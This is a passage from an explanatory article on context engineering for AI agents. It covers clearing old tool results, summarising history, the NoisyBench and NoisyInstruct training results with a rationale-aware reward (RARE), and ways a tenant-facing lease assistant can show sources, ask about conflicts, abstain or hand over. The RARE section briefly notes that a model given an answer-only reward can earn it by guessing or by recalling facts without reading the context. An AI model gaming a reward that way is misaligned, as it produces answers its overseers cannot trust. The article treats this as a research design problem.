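Much of the irrelevant text in an agent's context comes from its own earlier steps. After it opens 30 files, the first 29 may no longer matter, but their text is still in the context. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* uses "context engineering" to mean choosing which tokens a model should receive. A later Anthropic guide describes the aim as finding the smallest set of useful tokens, and covers three ways to do this: clearing old tool results, summarising the history, and saving notes outside the context for the agent to consult later.

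Clearing old tool results is the simplest approach. Anthropic's *Context editing* recommends it for agents that use tools heavily and no longer need the old results. An example in the documentation for Agno, a toolkit for building agents, starts clearing once the context contains more than two tool results and keeps only the newest. By default, the agent's requests to each tool stay in the context. An agent can therefore see which files it opened and reopen one to recover the cleared contents, provided that the file hasn't changed.

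Clearing can also cost money. Providers save their calculations for the beginning of a context and charge less when the next request starts with the same text. Agno warns that deleting something near the beginning can make the saved calculations useless from that point on.

Anthropic reports that clearing improved agents' performance by 29 percent on an internal test of complex searches, and by 39 percent when combined with saved notes. In a web-search test of 100 turns, clearing reduced token use by 84 percent and let agents finish tasks for which they would otherwise have run out of space. The token saving is easy to believe because the feature deletes text, but the performance figures are harder to use. AI Engineer, a conference organiser, points out that the announcement omits the starting score, sample size and scoring method, and leaves unclear whether the percentages are relative.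 If the agents originally scored 50 percent, a 39 percent improvement would raise the score to 69.5 percent if it is relative, or to 89 percent if it is in percentage points.

Summarising, also called compaction, replaces the history with a shorter account of it. When Claude Code does this, it keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs, drops repeated tool output, and continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, an outside summary of the company's guidance, developers should first make sure their summaries capture everything relevant, then cut what is unnecessary. This puts recall first, the reverse of what Gao and colleagues advise for search. The difference makes sense because an agent can usually search again, but it can't recover what a summary leaves out if the summary is all it keeps.

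The summarising agent in the table above gives an independent measure of summarising, although it summarised long inputs rather than an agent's own work. It made oversized inputs manageable, but it scored only 2 points more on OOLONG than GPT-5 with the whole input, and still scored almost nothing on OOLONG-Pairs. These tasks depend on details that a summary removes. To reduce cost, Zhang and colleagues used a much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, to write the summaries, so a stronger summariser might have scored higher. When Qwen3-Coder wrote its own summaries, its OOLONG score rose from 36.0 to 44.1.

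Lee and colleagues tested three other forms of context engineering on NoisyBench. One repeatedly refines the prompt, another keeps a memory of useful strategies, and the third organises the context as a set of written guidelines. None made models much more robust. The methods often removed only part of the irrelevant text and sometimes discarded information the model needed. They rely on language models to clean up the context, and the same irrelevant text can distract those models.

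A summary can also make a distractor more likely to mislead. If an agent opens the 2023 lease first and summarises it as "notice period: 30 days", the summary omits the date that would have exposed the mistake. Recording the source and date beside each fact, as in "30 days, lease signed 2023", adds only a few tokens and lets the agent notice the conflict at a later step.

### Training models to find the useful passage

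Lee and colleagues also tried to fix the problem through training. They built a set of training questions, called NoisyInstruct, with random documents, unrelated chats and hard distractors, and sometimes a hint containing useful information. They used it for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, and for reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

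An ordinary reward depends only on the final answer, so a model can earn it by guessing, or by remembering a fact without reading the context. The researchers therefore added a rationale-aware reward, or RARE. The model has to copy or paraphrase the helpful information into a marked part of its reasoning. A second model compares that part with the known hint and gives a reward if they match. For the tenant's question, the model would earn this reward for quoting the 60-day clause, even if it counted the days incorrectly.

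This table shows the results with hard distractors. The figures are ordinary averages of the 11 scores, not the researchers' harmonic means. The prompting method was designed to help models find and reason over material in a long context.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 34.4 | 26.8 | 50.3 |
| Prompting | 35.5 | 33.2 | 50.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25.2 | 34.7 | 33.7 |
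| Reward for the answer only | 40.8 | 39.7 | 50.8 |
| Reward for the answer, plus RARE | 42.9 | 42.4 | 52.7 |

Fine-tuning substantially lowered both Qwen models' scores. The researchers attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new examples. Prompting helped a little here, but it lowered the researchers' own average for all three models when the chats were unrelated.

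RARE gave the best result for each model, but most of the improvement in the two smaller ones came from reinforcement learning with the ordinary reward, and RARE added another 2 to 3 points. The largest model gained only 2.4 points in total, and its scores on the researchers' harmonic means rose by 2 to 7 percent across the three kinds of distractor. If larger models continue to gain less, the strongest current models might gain very little, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

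One of the paper's most impressive figures is wrong. The paper reports that RARE raised Qwen3-4B's average with random documents from 35.7 to 55.5, an increase of 55 percent. But the harmonic mean of the 11 scores in that row is 44.6, not 55.5, so the increase is about 25 percent.

The same procedure produced the hard distractors for both training and testing. The researchers checked that no questions overlapped, but a model could still learn to recognise the style of the distractors. The same might happen with training on the artificial arithmetic problems of GSM-DC. To use RARE, a landlord's company would need its own training questions with the helpful passages already marked, and a model whose weights it could change. Most companies will find it easier to wait for their supplier to do this work and then run the matched tests on the new version.

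### What the tenant sees

The remaining repairs are meant to limit the harm when the assistant picks the wrong passage. The first is to show the passage behind the answer. A reply that quotes the notice clause and labels it "lease signed 2023" lets the tenant point out that she signed a newer one. Software can also check that the quoted words appear in the document, which catches invented quotations but not real ones from the wrong lease.

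Showing the source doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since GPT-4.1 sometimes cited the correct record and still answered wrongly. The tenant also has to read and understand the passage. In the Oxford trial, people chose the correct medical suggestions only slightly more often than they would have by chance, so it would be unwise to rely on users to catch the assistant's mistakes.

When two passages conflict, the assistant can ask the tenant about them: "Your 2023 lease says 30 days and your 2025 lease says 60. Did you and the landlord both sign the 2025 one?" If answering takes a dollar's worth of the tenant's time, the question is worth asking if it prevents more than one $1,500 mistake in every 1,500 conversations. But the assistant can ask only if it receives both clauses, and a filter that removes near-duplicates may keep the wrong lease and hide the conflict. Chen and colleagues found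 that extra questions can also distract the model, so the assistant should ask only when the reply could change its answer.

If the tenant doesn't know which lease is in force, the assistant should abstain and explain what is missing. It should say "I can't find a signed copy of the 2025 lease" rather than just "I can't answer that", so that she knows what to look for.

The last step is to hand the question to a person, along with the original documents and the conflicting clauses. An employee who sees only the assistant's draft answer of 30 days may accept it, much as participants in the Oxford trial accepted wrong suggestions.

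The evidence described so far for these four remedies comes mainly from tests of models. People took part in the Oxford trial and the *LexPilot* exercise, but neither tested whether a quoted clause, a question about a conflict, an abstention or a handover reduces people's mistakes. A company can test this by giving volunteers a set of documents and comparing how many get the right moving-out date under each design.

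Handovers also need staff. If the assistant receives 1,000 questions a month and passes on 10 percent of them, and each takes ten minutes, staff will spend about 17 hours a month on them. The company also needs a plan for evenings and weekends, because a tenant whose notice is due on Sunday can't wait until the office opens on Monday.
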